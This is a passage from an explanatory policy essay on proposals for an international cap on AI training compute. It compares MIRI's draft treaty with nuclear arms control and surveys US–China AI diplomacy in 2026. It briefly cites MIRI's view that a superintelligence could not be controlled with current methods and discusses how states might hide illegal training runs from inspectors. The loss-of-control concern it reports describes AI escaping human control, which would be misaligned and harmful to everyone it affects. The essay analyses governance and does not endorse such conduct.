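A country that wanted a looser cap could therefore wait for better methods and block every reduction. MIRI proposes banning research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size could undo nearly two years of reductions at the threefold annual rate. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect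 whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The research ban makes the cap more durable, but it is also much more intrusive. Inspectors can count chips without checking what anyone thinks or publishes, whereas the ban would forbid research on some topics in mathematics and computer science. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend them as necessary. Anyone less worried about superintelligence will probably think the intrusion isn't justified.

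Neither draft sets an end date. The older one would let the agency lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that people could safely build AI at or above human level. MIRI wants to see a research field with years of success in controlling AI, along with protection against misuse, and expects this could take decades.

### What arms control shows

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a number and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Both continued to test underground.

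Seven inspections a year could deter a secret test that three would not. Suppose there are 20 unexplained tremors in a year and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose at random, three visits have a 15% chance of finding it and seven have a 35% chance. In the payoff example, a country does better by not testing once the chance of detection exceeds one third, which seven visits just achieve. Real inspectors would visit the most suspicious locations first, which would improve the odds in both cases.

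The 1963 treaty covered what the two sides could verify and left out the rest. A similar compromise for AI would be a high cap, which is much easier to verify than a low one. The precedent therefore supports an agreement, but a less strict one than MIRI wants.

In later treaties, rivals accepted extensive inspection when both wanted a deal. Scher and colleagues note that START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads and led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, inspectors stood outside former missile factories and could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, large vehicles as they left, but could not look around inside the factories. A data centre's owner might accept a similar arrangement, but measuring power and network traffic at the fence would reveal less about a training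 run than an x-ray reveals about a truck's contents.

The IAEA is the best model for a permanent inspectorate. It monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which underlies much of this work, has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard an agreement on AI would have to work better than the nuclear treaty has.

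Chips also differ from nuclear weapons in ways that make an agreement harder. Millions of them are already in commercial use, and their owners would want to keep using them, so a country that obeyed the cap would still have the means to break it. The closest nuclear equivalent is an enrichment plant, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But the compute needed for a given ability falls every year, while a bomb needs about as much of that material as it did decades ago. A trained model can also be copied, so members that seized an illegal model could not be sure they had the only copy. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from far away, but a training run produces no such signal. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a government would find it extremely difficult to copy their whole supply chain in secret.

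Arms control is in poor condition. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. China's nuclear build-up has added a third party to negotiations, and the treaty-based approach is unlikely to return. Perry World House sees more scope for modest agreements about AI in nuclear systems than for most other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons.

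### Could a state cheat in secret?

Scher and colleagues say the two main threats to their agreement are secret state programmes and countries that don't join. Hidden sites are hard to find, especially when a government helps conceal them.

Supporters can reply that detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. A secret programme needs chips, electricity, skilled people and months without a leak, and exposure at any point would restart the race. In the payoff example, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough, but that figure depends on the size of the prize. If a successful secret programme were worth 100 points instead of 4, because superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, the chance of detection would have to be about 98%.

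Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If its builder could, the temptation to cheat would be enormous and verification would have to be nearly perfect. MIRI believes that no one could control one with current methods. If MIRI is right, a government that cheated successfully would be destroyed along with its rivals, and a government that understood this would have no reason to try. So the agreement would be most stable among governments that share MIRI's fear, and most governments have not said that they do.

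A country could also break the agreement openly. It would still have its chips and employ its engineers, so it could start a very large training run within days. Destroying the chips would give the other members far more warning, perhaps a decade, but the world would lose the services that run on them. MIRI chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

### Power over other countries' computing

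An agency that knows where every large group of chips is, and can have them switched off, would have great power. MIRI's design would give most of that power to the United States and China. The council could invite other countries to join its discussions, but only full members could vote. Many governments already resent American control over the supply of chips, and sharing that control with China would do little to reassure some of them.

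Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that without an agreement, a private company may build superintelligence under little public oversight. That would leave between one and ten people in control of what they consider the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse by governments, they suggest narrow legal authority, openness and shared control over the most sensitive powers.

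The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. It is weaker if the danger is distant or exaggerated, because the world would then have accepted the surveillance without avoiding anything. More seats on the council would spread the power, but each new member with a veto would make it harder to lower the cap or approve an inspection.

### Where diplomacy stands

MIRI also concedes that the political will for its agreement does not exist. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later. Talks between the United States and China have reached the first step at most.

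China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel, did not define an incident and did not specify what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

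In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

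Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account was less specific. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

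The agreement on military decisions resembles part of an earlier proposal by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes their recommendations, published in September. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of automation.

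These rules cover the use of AI, and the recommendations described there include no limit on chips or training compute. They would also face an old problem with hotlines. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials did not answer American calls. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

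Experts disagree about how far the official dialogue should go. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to aim for safety agreements that place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects that goal because it would treat talks about reducing risk as an arms-control negotiation. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire later said that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

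The incident channel could still make it easier to set up a limit later. Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier on Chinese chipmakers, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. They would probably need technical staff for this. A compute cap would need similar institutions to collect reports on training runs, although a company has more reason to hide an illegal run than an accident.

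For now, the American position rules out going further. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China calls for more international cooperation but argues that safety should not become an excuse for technological barriers, which is how it sees the American chip controls. Bessent has said those controls will stay. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
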